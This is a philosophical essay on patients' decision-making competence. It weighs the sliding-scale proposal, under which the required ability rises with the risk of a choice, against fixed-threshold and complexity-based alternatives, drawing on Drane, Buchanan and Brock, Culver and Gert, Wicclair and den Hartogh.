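# Risk-relative standards of competence and the asymmetry between consent and refusal

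## What makes a person competent to decide?

In medical ethics and law, competence means having enough ability to make a particular decision for it to count as one's own. Questions of competence come up mostly in hospitals, where a patient must accept or refuse treatment and the staff must know whether the answer binds them. The law of many Western countries includes a presumption of competence, which means that an adult patient decides unless someone shows that she can't.

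Competence to decide is a fairly young topic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* (revised in 2020), Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland trace it to the rise of informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century. Before then, doctors and clinical researchers made many decisions on other people's behalf. Giving patients a say required a fair way of telling who could make their own decisions. Many health professionals now think of valid consent as a checklist: the patient is competent, the doctor discloses the relevant information, the patient understands it, and the patient chooses voluntarily. Competence and understanding are separate items because having an ability is different from using it. A competent patient can still get the facts wrong, and the obvious remedy then is to explain them again rather than hand the decision to someone else.

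*Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (Pugh, 2024) gives the example of Joe, a patient with cancer. His doctors caught it early, the diseased tissue is fairly easy to reach, and a surgeon can remove it in a safe, straightforward operation that may save his life. Joe can agree to the operation or refuse it.

(A warning about words. Half of the literature on this subject says "capacity" where the other half says "competence". In Britain "capacity" is usually the legal term, and the English statute is the Mental Capacity Act; in the United States it is "competence" that has the legal ring. Some writers sort the two by who makes the finding, so that clinicians assess capacity and judges rule on competence. Hawkins and Charland point out that this breaks down in practice: a clinician's finding typically has legal authority until someone challenges it in court, and judges in treatment cases now often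 ask the clinician's question, which is whether this patient can make this decision. The word from here on is "competence", including for authors who prefer the other one.)

### What the finding settles

In Pugh's account, whether Joe is competent determines who decides about his operation. If Joe is competent, he has decisional authority, the standing to have others respect his choice, even if he refuses the operation and the refusal is terrible for him. Physicians respect this kind of authority when they accept a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving blood transfusion. If Joe is not competent, a surrogate, usually a family member, decides for him, guided by what would be good for him. A surrogate who thinks the operation is best can authorize it over Joe's objection.

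The same refusal can settle the matter or be one consideration among several, depending on whether the person is found competent.

Incompetent patients lose the authority to decide, but Hawkins and Charland stress that their wishes still bear on the decision, since how well a life goes depends partly on what the person living it cares about. Forced treatment may also fail if the patient fights it, and someone with a chronic mental illness who will need care again next year may stop trusting the people who provide it. Hawkins and Charland also describe an argument by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska about people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease. Many of them can no longer follow the facts well enough to make treatment decisions, but they still value some things. Jaworska thinks that carers should, within reason, help them pursue those things instead of turning immediately to instructions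 they wrote before they fell ill.

### Why a competent choice wins

Pugh holds that respect for autonomy rests on more than people's reliability as judges of their own interests. The natural explanation of why Joe's choice should take priority over Joe's good is that Joe knows better than anyone what is good for him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin named this the evidentiary view, and Pugh follows him in finding it inadequate. Dworkin's counterexample is a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for him and smokes anyway. Most people think others should let him smoke, but their reason can't be that his choice is the best evidence of his interests, because he himself would agree that it isn't. Dworkin proposes that people need autonomy to live a life structured by their own values, while other philosophers draw on Kant. Pugh does not choose among these accounts, because his argument requires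 only that the evidentiary view is inadequate.

If competent choices deserved respect only because competent people tend to choose well, a visibly bad choice would be a good reason to set aside the chooser's authority. Anyone who wants to defend a Jehovah's Witness's right to refuse a blood transfusion therefore needs another reason to respect competent choices.

Most of this debate uses terms from Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law. Soft paternalism means overriding a person's choice for her own good when the choice is not autonomous, and hard paternalism means doing so when it is. If Joe refuses surgery because he is delirious and believes that the surgeon is an impostor, operating anyway would be soft paternalism. If he has understood everything, thought about it for a week, and would still rather take his chances with the cancer, operating would be hard paternalism. On Pugh's account,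 the competence requirement allows soft paternalism but not hard paternalism. This is close to John Stuart Mill's view that a person's own good is not a "sufficient warrant" for interfering with his liberty.

On the procedural view that Pugh adopts, a decision is autonomous if the person reached it in the right sort of way, which includes sufficiently understanding the relevant information. An autonomous decision can therefore be unwise. Competence is the set of abilities a person needs to decide autonomously.

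Hawkins and Charland are more sceptical about the connection between competence and autonomy. They think that philosophical theories of autonomy are too abstract to guide anyone at a bedside, and too demanding, since many of them would count far too many ordinary decisions as non-autonomous. In their account, the working notion of competence developed from practice, largely without help from those theories, and whether a competent decision is also autonomous remains an open question. The two positions are partly compatible, because Pugh's is about what justifies the competence requirement and theirs is mostly about where the criteria came from. But if competent decisions are not always autonomous, the requirement does not fully match Feinberg's distinction. Some patients would pass as competent while making choices that are not really their own, and the requirement would still protect those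 choices.

Pugh notes that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges the competence requirement, and that some recent authors want clinicians to abandon the concept of competence altogether. He sets these challenges aside to ask how the requirement should work if there is to be one.

### Status, outcome and function

An assessor could judge competence by broadly three things: the kind of person the patient is, the choice she makes, or how well she can go about making it.

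A status test judges competence by category. Infants and unconscious patients cannot decide, so nobody needs to interview them. The test causes problems when the category is a diagnosis. Hawkins and Charland describe a history in which others assumed that anyone with a mental illness or cognitive impairment was incompetent to make any decision, and many people lost large freedoms as a result. Most specialists now hold that a diagnosis alone does not prove incompetence, and that one has to find out whether the illness is undermining the patient's ability to make the particular decision.

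Under an outcome test, a patient's competence depends on what he chooses. If Joe refuses a safe operation that could save his life, he counts as incompetent because he refused it. In the fairly recent past, doctors often reasoned this way and overrode refusals of treatment they thought beneficial. The objection is that the test leaves patients with nothing to decide, since they count as competent only if they agree with the doctor. People also differ in what they value. Hawkins and Charland give the example of a patient on long-term dialysis who has no prospect of a transplant, finds her existence unbearable, and accepts death as the only way out. Most dialysis patients choose differently, but that doesn't show that anything is wrong with her mind.

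Clinicians and most theorists now favour functional tests, which assess how the patient arrives at a decision. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) expresses the idea in two principles. Assessors should consider the person's ability to decide, not the outcome she wants, and they should never assume that she lacks this ability because she has a disability.

A functional assessment usually tests whether the patient can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to her, reason with them (for instance, by weighing risks against benefits) and express a choice, if only by blinking. Almost all theorists accept that each of these four abilities is necessary to some degree. They disagree more about whether the four are enough, and some would add requirements about emotions, values or authenticity.

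A functional test can distinguish patients whom an outcome test, which looks only at the decision, would treat alike. Hawkins and Charland discuss two patients who refuse treatment. One is an elderly woman with gangrenous feet. She can repeat back that her surgeons want to amputate and think she may die otherwise, but she seems confused and talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. The other is a Christian Scientist who hears the doctor out but holds that only prayer can heal. Neither believes what the doctor says, but the woman seems to have lost touch with reality and may therefore fail the test's appreciation requirement, whereas the Christian Scientist disagrees because of religious doctrine.

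Some writers think the outcome of a decision should still count in judging competence. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert describe a severely depressed patient for whom every other treatment has failed. She refuses electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to induce a seizure, because the procedure terrifies her, although she once consented to it and got better. Her reasoning is coherent and, given how frightened she is, refusing serves what she currently cares about most. Culver and Gert nevertheless think that her refusal is irrational and that doctors should be able to treat her as incompetent. They propose identifying such cases by asking how most reasonable people would judge.

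This case is hard, and a purely procedural test seems to have no good way of identifying it. But Hawkins and Charland think the proposed solution is worse than the problem, and they seem right. People disagree deeply about how much suffering is too much, so asking how most reasonable people would judge the dialysis patient would either give no answer or let the majority's values decide when someone else may stop treatment.

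On the functional view, doctors can still take into account what a patient chooses. In practice, a surprising refusal often prompts the first doubts about competence. If Joe refuses, his surgeon has good reason to ask why, but may not treat the refusal itself as proof that he is incompetent.

### A yes-or-no verdict on a matter of degree

Assessors used to think of competence as something a person either had or lacked in general. Some areas of law still work that way, as when a court finds someone unable to manage her affairs and a guardian takes over a whole range of decisions. In medicine, nearly everyone now judges competence decision by decision. One reason is that a patient may understand one decision but not a harder one. Another is that a patient's competence can change with time and surroundings. A drug may leave her confused for a few hours but lucid before the next dose, and someone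 with moderate dementia may do much worse in a strange room or with a stranger present. Hawkins and Charland conclude that assessors should try to evaluate people when they are at their best.

People can understand and reason better or worse, but a judgment of competence has to be yes or no, because someone must have the final say and no one can partly have it. So there has to be a threshold, a level of ability at which a person counts as competent. Anyone past it has full authority over the decision, and greater ability adds no further authority. An oncologist with the same tumour as Joe would understand the operation far better than he does, but if both are past the threshold, she has no more say over her treatment than he has over his.

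No fact about the brain determines where the threshold for competence should go, and assessors can err in both directions. A false positive, which finds an incompetent person competent, leaves her without protection she needed. A false negative, which finds a competent person incompetent, takes away her power to direct her own life. Hawkins and Charland call both moral failures.

They identify one firm constraint, inclusivity, which requires an account of competence to count most ordinary adults as competent most of the time. An account that fails this is wrong for that reason alone, because people in general are free to make most choices about their own lives, including self-harming ones. The constraint limits how much a standard can demand of people's ability to imagine their future feelings. Some theorists have said that appreciating a decision involves being able to imagine what each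 possible future would feel like, which seems reasonable to ask of Joe before he gambles with his life. But psychologists have repeatedly found that most people are very poor at predicting how they will feel in future circumstances, so a threshold that demanded much of this skill would disqualify a large part of the adult population.

Inclusivity rules out a threshold that is very high for every decision, but it allows the threshold to vary between decisions. Many writers think it should rise with the stakes, so that Joe would need more ability to refuse the operation than to accept it.

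## How does a sliding scale of competence work, and why use one?

A sliding scale of competence requires more of the patient or the assessor as the stakes of the decision rise. Most versions require greater ability from the patient. A man refusing heart surgery needs the same four abilities as a man choosing a cough medicine, but to a greater degree.

### How a clinical habit became a proposal

The sliding scale began as a description of what doctors were already doing. In 1977 the psychiatrist Loren Roth, the lawyer Alan Meisel and the sociologist Charles Lidz sorted the available tests of competence into five kinds. A clinician could check whether the patient expresses any choice, whether the choice is reasonable, whether she has rational reasons for it, whether she can understand the relevant information, or whether she has in fact understood it. They compared the search for a single correct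 test to the search for the Holy Grail. In practice, they thought, the test clinicians applied depended on whether the treatment's likely benefits outweighed its risks and whether the patient accepted or refused it.

Even in this first version, the strict test applied to choices that looked bad for the patient, so refusing was not always harder than consenting. If a treatment's expected benefits outweighed its risks, a patient who refused it faced the strict test and a patient who agreed faced a lenient one. If the risks outweighed the expected benefits, the pattern reversed.

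Roth, Meisel and Lidz were mostly describing this pattern. Five years later, the President's Commission, an official American body, recommended something like it in *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report on informed consent. The Commission wrote that when a decision has minor consequences, the required level of ability may be "appropriately reduced (even though the constituent elements remain the same)", and assessors may also look less closely at whether the patient reaches that reduced level. This lowers the standard for minor decisions rather than raising it for major ones, although the two are equivalent once someone has set the levels. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023), in *Risk and Capacity*, note that the Commission never used the phrase "sliding scale", which spread through the literature that followed the report.

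In articles published in 1984 and 1985, the bioethicist James Drane turned the idea into a three-level scheme with the slogan "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard." Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, two philosophers who had worked on the Commission's report, then wrote the most influential defence. It appeared first in *Deciding for Others* (1986), an article about decisions for incompetent elderly people, and then in a 1990 book with the same main title.

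Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argue for or against the sliding-scale proposal, and 22 of them hold that the threshold itself should vary with risk. Support was strongest early on, when six of the eight publications from before 1990 took that position. The review left out purely descriptive work and dates the debate from Drane's 1984 article, which is a reasonable starting point for the debate, although the pattern being debated is older.

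### Drane's three tiers

Drane's most lenient standard covers choices that are safe and plainly in the patient's interest, typically agreeing to an effective, low-risk treatment for an acute illness. The patient only has to be aware of her situation and go along with the proposal. Drane accepted that many children and many people with mild dementia would meet this standard.

The middle standard applies when the doctors are unsure of the diagnosis, the illness is chronic, or the treatment is riskier or has serious alternatives. A typical example is deciding whether to have elective surgery for a long-standing complaint. Besides awareness and assent, this standard requires the patient to understand her condition and the options, including what might go wrong with each, and to choose on the basis of that understanding.

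Drane reserved the strictest standard for choices that are very dangerous and that most doctors and other people would consider irrational, such as refusing an effective treatment for a life-threatening illness. To meet it, the patient must appreciate what she is doing, which for Drane means that she understands, critically and reflectively, her illness and what refusal will mean for her. She must also be able to give reasons and connect them to her beliefs and values. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood can meet this standard if she can explain her faith and knows she may die.

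Joe, the cancer patient offered a safe operation, falls under the lenient standard if he consents and the strictest if he refuses. If his tumour were slow-growing, so that surgery and monitoring were both sensible, the middle standard would apply whether he consented or refused.

Drane's tiers require different abilities as the danger grows, whereas the Commission kept the elements of competence constant and varied the amount required. Drane's patient needs awareness in the lowest tier, understanding in the middle and appreciation in the highest. This makes the scheme easier to use, since an assessor can more easily tell whether a patient has given reasons than whether he has understood something 20% better. It also makes the scheme abrupt, because a slightly worse prognosis can move a decision into a higher tier, where a patient who passed comfortably last week may now have to explain her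 values.

### Expected harm, compared with the alternatives

In *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock distinguish four questions that discussions of competence often conflate: what competence is, what standard a person must meet, how to test whether she meets it, and who should decide. On a sliding scale, the standard varies with the stakes, but the concept of competence stays the same.

They argue for a variable standard because choices made with the same level of understanding and reasoning can lead to very different amounts of harm. In a passage that Shipsides and colleagues quote, they write that the expected harm ranges "from virtually none to the most serious, including major disability or death". They conclude that the standard should vary, at least in part, with the expected harms and benefits to the patient of acting on her choice.

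Expected harm takes in both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Buchanan and Brock compare the expected result of what the patient has chosen with the expected result of the alternatives, and their 1990 book illustrates three levels:

- A patient consents to a lumbar puncture because her doctors suspect meningitis. Her choice is much better than the alternatives, so she needs only a low level of competence.
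- A patient with breast cancer chooses to have the lump removed rather than the whole breast. Her choice is about as good as the alternatives, and she needs a moderate level.
- A patient refuses a simple operation to remove an inflamed appendix. Her choice is much worse than having the operation, and she needs a high level.

On this account, the standard of competence depends on how the risks of a choice compare with those of the alternatives, so a dangerous procedure doesn't by itself raise the standard. Suppose an operation kills one patient in ten. If the disease kills nine in ten of those who go without surgery, consenting is by far the safer choice and takes little competence. If the disease kills only one in a hundred, consenting to the same operation adds nine percentage points to the risk of death, and a patient needs more competence to consent than to refuse.

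Buchanan and Brock also explain why the required level of competence should depend on the comparison. When the patient with suspected meningitis accepts the lumbar puncture, other people's assessment of the risks and benefits already gives grounds for believing that her choice will serve her good, so little depends on her own reasoning. When a patient refuses to have his appendix out, other people's assessment supports the operation. The only reason left to think that refusing is good for him is that he has considered it in light of his own values, so it is important that he can do this well. Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of course notes on their work, adds that doctors know more than patients about treatments, so refusing medical advice requires more ability than accepting it.

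This reasoning is close to the evidentiary view that Dworkin and Pugh reject. Buchanan and Brock don't rely on it alone, since they also value self-determination for its own sake. But someone who thinks a competent choice has authority whether or not it is good evidence of anything will find the meningitis and appendix cases less persuasive than they first seem.

The proposal's best-known image comes from *Assessing Competence to Consent to Treatment* (1998), in which the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum compared a judgment of competence to a balance with a movable fulcrum, the point on which the beam pivots. As Shipsides and colleagues summarize it, the amount of ability a patient needs varies continuously with the ratio of risk to gain in her choice. This avoids Drane's abrupt steps between tiers, but it gives assessors less guidance, because they still have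 to work out how far the fulcrum has moved.

### One patient, two decisions

Berens and Kim illustrate the scale with a patient choosing between two similarly effective antibiotics and a patient deciding whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Suppose both patients are the same woman, Ruth, and that assessors could score her decision-making ability from 0 to 100. No such scoring is possible, and the numbers here are invented. Ruth scores 55. If the threshold for choosing an antibiotic is 30, she is competent to choose, and her doctor prescribes whichever she picks. But if the threshold for withdrawing life support is 75, the same score is too low, and a surrogate decides for her.

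Because she scores 55 for both decisions, no fixed threshold can produce this pair of results. She could make both decisions under a threshold of 50 and neither under a threshold of 75.

Shipsides and colleagues call this version, in which the required ability itself changes with the risk, a risk-ability scale. They distinguish it from two other responses to risk that writers often confuse with it.

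On a risk-evidence scale, the threshold stays fixed, but the assessor needs stronger evidence that the patient is above it when the decision is riskier. Suppose the threshold is always 50 and Ruth's 55 is only an estimate, from an interview with a typical error of 10 points in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that her true ability exceeds 50 is about 69%. That may be good enough for antibiotics. For life support the assessor might insist on 95%, in which case Ruth fails for now. But if repeated interviews confirm the estimate of 55 and shrink the error to 3 points, the chance rises to just over 95% and she passes. On the risk-ability scale, the extra interviews would not help her, because they would only make assessors more certain that she is below 75.

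On a risk-investment scale, the time, money and expertise that go into the assessment rise with the risk. The doctor might talk to Ruth for two minutes about the antibiotics, but bring in a psychiatrist for an afternoon to assess her decision about the life support. The threshold and the required degree of confidence can both stay the same. Ruth then passes for both decisions unless the longer assessment produces a different estimate.

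| Kind of scale | Antibiotics | Stopping life support | What could reverse a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-ability | Threshold 30: Ruth passes | Threshold 75: Ruth fails | An improvement in Ruth's ability |
| Risk-evidence | Threshold 50, more than 50% confidence: Ruth passes | Threshold 50, 95% confidence: Ruth fails at first | Better evidence of the same ability |
| Risk-investment | Threshold 50, short conversation: Ruth passes | Threshold 50, long assessment: Ruth passes if the estimate holds | No failure here unless the estimate falls |

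A hospital can use all three scales together. The President's Commission seems to have wanted a mixture, because it mentioned both a lower level of ability and less scrutiny.

A risk-evidence scale must specify whether the evidence is for competence or for incompetence. Shipsides and colleagues introduce it as a scale on which the evidence needed for a finding of *in*capacity varies, but their example is a judge who needs more and clearer evidence before finding someone capable of a high-risk investment. These have opposite effects. When the stakes are grave, requiring stronger proof that Ruth is incompetent leaves her in control of her life support until somebody produces that proof, whereas requiring stronger proof that she is competent takes control away from her until she or her doctors produce it. Berens and Kim use the second reading, which requires the extra evidence for a finding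 of competence, and so does the table above.

The labels matter for the rest of the argument because most people who reject the risk-ability scale still think risk should affect the assessment in some way. Twelve of the 41 publications in Berens and Kim's review support only a version in which the evidence or confidence varies, and only seven support neither that nor a moving threshold. None of the critics attacks the evidence version. A person can therefore share the common feeling that assessors should be more careful with Ruth's life support than with her antibiotics, but deny that she needs more ability to decide about it. Arguments for the sliding scale need more than that feeling to support a moving threshold in particular.

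### The case for letting the threshold move

The most common argument in Berens and Kim's review, found in 17 of the 41 publications, is that a sliding scale fits what people already do. Buchanan and Brock call it "more consonant with the way people actually make informal competency determinations". This seems true. A family will let a grandmother with moderate dementia decide what to wear and what to have for lunch, but will phone a lawyer when she says she is giving her house to a new neighbour.

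Still, the argument is not very strong. Culver and Gert object that agreement with a "vague and confused" legal tradition is a poor reason for adopting a misleading definition. A simpler problem is that we can't tell from the family's call to a lawyer whether they are raising the threshold, want better evidence, or are just taking more trouble because more depends on the answer.

Fourteen publications argue that a sliding scale best balances self-determination against welfare. On this view, competence rules exist both to let people run their own lives and to protect those who would come to harm by trying. The Stanford University notes describe the extremes. If being able to express a preference is enough for competence, the patient's welfare is at risk. If she counts as competent only when she decides as a reasonable person would, self-determination gets too little weight. Between the extremes,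 the right trade-off depends on how much of each value is at stake in each case. Taking the choice of antibiotic away from Ruth would limit her self-determination somewhat and protect her from almost nothing. Taking away the decision about life support would limit it more, perhaps much more, but it might save her life.

As Ruth's case shows, a graver decision can put more of both welfare and self-determination at stake. Few decisions matter more to a person's control over her life than whether to go on living. Supporters of the sliding scale therefore have to claim that, as decisions get graver, the welfare at stake usually grows faster than the self-determination at stake. Perhaps it does, but Berens and Kim found that authors who appeal to balancing mostly do not explain it in any detail, and they would need to explain this part of it.

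As an alternative to the balancing explanation, Alec Buchanan (not the Buchanan who co-wrote *Deciding for Others*) suggests in *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment* (2004) that people may simply want more room for error when the consequences are serious. That explanation would also change what evidence doctors ought to offer, and it fits a scale for evidence better than the balancing argument does.

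A third argument is that any fixed threshold would be too high for minor decisions or too low for grave ones. Suppose a hospital must choose a single number and, with life support in mind, chooses 75. Ruth and everyone else between 30 and 75 would lose their authority over antibiotics, haircuts and dinner. Drane, Buchanan and Brock, and the legal scholar Bruce Winick all argue along these lines that a fixed standard would be more paternalistic than a sliding one. Winick adds that holding every impaired person to a high standard for every decision would use up scarce resources with little benefit. A low fixed number would avoid these problems, but it would allow someone who can barely follow the conversation to have the ventilator switched off.

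This argument has force, and it fits Hawkins and Charland's inclusivity constraint, but two replies weaken it. First, a fixed threshold could sit at 50 instead of 75 or 30. It might then disqualify few people from small choices and still catch the most worrying large ones, though whether it would is an empirical question that invented numbers can't settle. Second, people can get what they want without having the authority to choose it. If Ruth is incompetent to choose an antibiotic, her surrogate can ask which one she likes and get it for her. She loses less than the argument suggests, but she still loses something, because on a sliding scale the choice is hers and nobody has to approve it.

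Mark Wicclair, the philosopher who developed much of the early criticism of the sliding scale, worried about the low end for the opposite reason. If the threshold drops far enough whenever patients agree with their doctors, they will count as competent "regardless of their mental status" (quoted in Berens and Kim). Agreement from someone who doesn't understand what is happening would then count as consent. Drane's lenient standard is open to this worry. A patient who is aware of her situation and goes along with the treatment has done very little deciding, and it might be more honest to say that her doctors are treating her in her best interests and that she doesn't object.

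According to the Stanford notes, Buchanan and Brock prefer a "decision-relative" standard to a "fixed minimal capacity" partly because it confines findings of incompetence to particular contexts. But any standard that judges people one decision at a time does this. Under a single threshold of 50, Ruth can be incompetent to make some decisions and competent to make others if her score differs between them. This reason therefore supports judging each decision separately, which nearly everyone already accepts, but not the separate proposal to raise the threshold with risk.

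### Is there a natural fixed level?

The most interesting argument for a variable threshold is that its opponents must explain how much ability is enough, and why, if risk plays no part. Brock raised this challenge, and den Hartogh developed it furthest in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015). In his view, knowing how well people can understand and reason doesn't tell us where competence begins, though many writers talk as if it did. People's abilities are a matter of fact, but calling some level of ability "enough" is a judgment about who should have authority. We can't make that judgment without knowing why people should have authority over their own lives in the first place.

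Suppose people should have authority over their decisions simply because they have an interest in controlling their own lives, whatever the effects on their welfare. Den Hartogh argues that anyone who can tell the options apart and pick one should then have that authority, because she is exercising control. That would put the threshold for competence near zero, well below where anyone puts it. Setting it higher to protect people from bad outcomes means taking welfare into account, and since much more welfare is at stake in some decisions than in others, the threshold will then have to vary.

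A defender of the fixed threshold can adopt a richer idea of autonomy, on which a person is autonomous when she shapes her life by a fairly stable and coherent pattern of values. This gives a reason to require more than picking, since a muddled choice may not express her values at all. But den Hartogh thinks the threshold still varies with what is at stake for the person's autonomy, even if her welfare is not considered. Some decisions put much more of the shape of a life at risk than others, so it is reasonable to require more competence for them.

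Den Hartogh argues that either the threshold for competence is absurdly low or something besides ability helps to set it. He admits that he hasn't proved this, and says he aims to challenge supporters of a fixed threshold to produce an explanation.

Defenders of a fixed threshold can say more in reply than he allows, at least to the second half of the argument. Whether a choice expresses a person's values is a separate question from how important it is that it does. Ruth's choice of antibiotic and her choice about life support could be equally her own, although far more depends on the second. Someone who agrees with Pugh that competence is whatever ability a person needs to decide autonomously can therefore say that the threshold is the ability to make a choice that is one's own, and that the stakes affect only how carefully others should check. This does not answer the demand for a number,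 because it is still vague how much understanding makes a choice one's own. A defender of the fixed threshold will have to draw a line somewhere in the vague range.

But if vagueness about where to put the threshold counts against a fixed standard, it should count at least as much against a sliding scale, which needs a threshold for every level of risk. Supporters of the sliding scale have said little about where those thresholds lie. Malcolm Parker, another critic whom Berens and Kim quote, complains that most accounts call for a higher standard when the risk is higher but never describe the different standards. That is a little unfair to Drane, who did describe his three, but it seems a fair criticism of the continuous versions.

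Den Hartogh thinks the sliding scale gives roughly the right verdicts about who should decide, but that it is misleading to present them as findings about ability, because they rest partly on considerations of welfare. Whether that makes the scale disguised paternalism is a separate dispute.

### Difficulty or danger?

The two verdicts about Ruth assumed that she scored the same on both decisions. In a real hospital she might understand the antibiotics decision well but struggle to follow the discussion of life support, scoring 55 on the first and 40 on the second. A fixed threshold of 50 would then let her choose the antibiotic but not stop the life support. These are the same verdicts the sliding scale gives, even though a fixed threshold doesn't vary with risk.

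A rival explanation is that grave decisions tend to be complicated, with uncertain prognoses and several treatments to compare. People who think that graver decisions call for more ability may therefore be attributing to the danger a need that comes from the difficulty. Wicclair suggested this when criticizing Buchanan and Brock, and four other publications in Berens and Kim's review do the same. *Complexity, Not Severity* (2022) builds on the suggestion, proposing that the threshold should rise or fall only with the cognitive complexity of the decision.

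The proposal is attractive because everyone agrees that harder tasks take more ability, and because a standard based on complexity depends only on what the patient can do, not on how serious the outcome might be.

It is easy to find cases that test the proposal by separating difficulty from danger. Even Parker, who opposes the sliding scale, points out that a high-risk procedure may be "extremely straightforward" and a low-risk one quite complicated. A man with bacterial meningitis who refuses antibiotics has very little to understand, since he will probably recover with the drug and die without it. If complexity alone sets the threshold, this decision should need about as much ability as choosing between soup and salad. Hardly anyone would accept that. Now suppose a patient must choose between two equally good antibiotics that differ in their dosing schedules, interactions with food and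 rules about sunlight, where the worst result of a poor choice is a mild stomach ache. Many healthy adults might be unable to compare them properly, yet no one would appoint a surrogate for a patient who got confused halfway through and just picked one.

Both cases seem to favour risk over complexity, but a defender of complexity has a reasonable reply to the first. A patient can easily repeat "without the drug I will probably die" but may find it hard to appreciate. He has to grasp that the sentence is about him, think about a future that he will not be in, and weigh that against whatever is making him refuse. The gravity of a choice can therefore make it hard even when it looks simple. In the blue-box case, a defender of complexity can say that the patient is incompetent to compare the antibiotics, and that nobody says so because the finding would make no difference. This reply is consistent,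 but it concedes that risk determines when anyone acts on a finding of incompetence.

A cleaner test holds the difficulty constant and changes only the stakes. Shipsides and colleagues describe two people, A and B, who are recovering from head injuries and want to make a risky, unsecured investment. A is putting in a tiny fraction of his savings and B is putting in nearly everything he has. The investment can be the same for both, with the same prospectus and odds. B has one more fact to understand, that he could lose almost all his money, but that fact is simple. If B should face a stricter assessment than A, as most people would probably say, then complexity cannot be the whole reason.

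(Another of their pairs looks similar but works less well as a test. One patient has an offer of a well-tried treatment with minimal side effects, and the other has an offer of an experimental treatment that severely harms a small number of people. The experimental treatment is riskier, but it is also harder to think about, since it involves small probabilities of serious harm, so a stricter standard for that patient could be a response to either.)

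Seven publications in Berens and Kim's review, by both critics and supporters of the sliding scale, argue that complexity can't replace risk. A and B suggest that they are right. Complexity surely matters, and the sliding scale probably appeals to us partly because grave medical decisions are so often complicated, but a difference in stakes still seems to matter once complexity is set aside.

We cannot tell from B's case alone which scale it supports. If he loses his savings because he was never able to weigh the risk, the loss is enormous. That is a reason for a judge to want better evidence about B than about A, or to spend a day on the assessment instead of ten minutes. It may or may not also be a reason to require B to be better at making decisions than A.

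## Does the sliding scale let others override choices they dislike?

If B needs more ability than A to make the same investment, someone has to judge that B's stakes are high. That person may also think the investment is a terrible idea. Critics of the sliding scale worry that assessors will conflate these judgments, and that people will lose authority over their choices because others dislike them. In Feinberg's terms, the charge is that the scale lets assessors practise hard paternalism and record it as soft. Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications and found the charge of paternalism in 11 and a defence against it in 13.

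### One question or two?

In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990), Culver and Gert describe a man so depressed that he has stopped eating and drinking in order to die. Several antidepressants have failed, and he refuses electroconvulsive therapy. He has no delusions. He knows that he will die if he keeps refusing food and that his doctors think his illness is probably reversible, but he says he no longer wants to be cured. Culver and Gert think he is fully competent and that his doctors should treat him despite his refusal.

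They can hold both views because they separate whether the man is able to decide from whether anyone should abide by his decision. For them, he is able to decide if he understands the information, appreciates that it applies to him and realizes that the choice is his. Whether to abide by his decision depends on how irrational it is. They call a decision irrational if the person knows or should know that it will lead to a harm such as death, pain or disability, and has no adequate reason for accepting that harm. They would force treatment on a competent patient only if refusing meant death or serious permanent injury, and only if refusing would still be irrational after counting the harm of the force itself.

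They object that the sliding scale merges these questions. The bioethicist Carl Elliott and Mark Wicclair say the same, and eight publications in the review make the objection. Culver and Gert illustrate it with two doctors who examine a patient with puzzling symptoms. One doctor thinks the condition is probably not dangerous and the other thinks it is, but both want more tests. The patient understands all this, including the disagreement, but he is in no pain and would rather wait. Under Drane's tiers, the first doctor should find him competent and the second may find him incompetent, although they agree about everything they have observed in him. If competence is an attribute of the person, it should change only when something about the person changes.

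Dan Brock replied that a finding of competence is meant to settle who decides. He and Allen Buchanan had written that its main function is to separate people whose decisions bind others from those who need a surrogate. On this view, an assessor may consider anything that bears on who should decide, including the stakes. They called the rival procedure a two-step model, in contrast to their own one-step model.

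Ruth scores 55 on the invented scale of ability, and the two models treat her differently. A one-step assessor considers her ability and the stakes together, sets the threshold for stopping life support at 75, and finds her incompetent. A two-step assessor compares her score with a fixed threshold of 50, finds her competent, and then asks whether the harm is bad enough to overrule her anyway. Both may keep the ventilator running, but the first records in Ruth's notes that she could not make the decision, while the second records that he overruled a competent patient.

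The two-step model does not necessarily protect patients any better than the sliding scale, because it allows doctors to overrule competent people. Culver and Gert accept this and point out that involuntary commitment to hospital already worked that way when they wrote. Under the statutes of nearly every American state, commitment depended on whether someone had a mental disorder and was dangerous. Utah's statute was the only one that made it depend on whether the person was competent to decide about hospital.

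Brock's reply seems to answer the charge of confusion, since people may define a term to suit their purpose. But it doesn't answer den Hartogh's complaint that a judgment based partly on welfare is taken as a finding about ability. If a doctor tells Ruth's family that she is incompetent, they will think this describes her mind, when it also partly reflects how much the doctor fears the outcome.

### Can an alarming choice ever pass?

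Many hospitals and courts endorse the rule that nobody may overrule a competent patient for her own good. Wicclair argues that a standard of competence that varies with risk turns this rule into a tautology. If "competent" partly means "someone we shouldn't overrule for her own good", the rule only forbids overruling people we shouldn't overrule. Culver and Gert call the result "mere verbal adherence" to the rule.

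Brock conceded that the rule would be empty if assessors could find a patient incompetent merely because they thought overruling her was justified. On his account, they must also find a shortfall in her understanding or reasoning. A man who refuses to have his appendix out but thoroughly understands his situation would then count as competent, however much his surgeon dislikes the decision.

This answer works only if the scale has a top that people can reach. If a score of 90 is enough for any decision, a patient who scores 90 can't be overruled as incompetent, but she has no such guarantee if assessors can raise the threshold from 75 to 95 when a refusal alarms them. Wicclair feared that people who favour paternalism at high stakes would set standards "arbitrarily and unattainably high". Since nobody measures ability in numbers, an assessor might do this without noticing. Culver and Gert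 suggest checking for this by asking what the patient could do to demonstrate his competence while still making the same choice. An assessor who can't think of anything is objecting to the choice itself.

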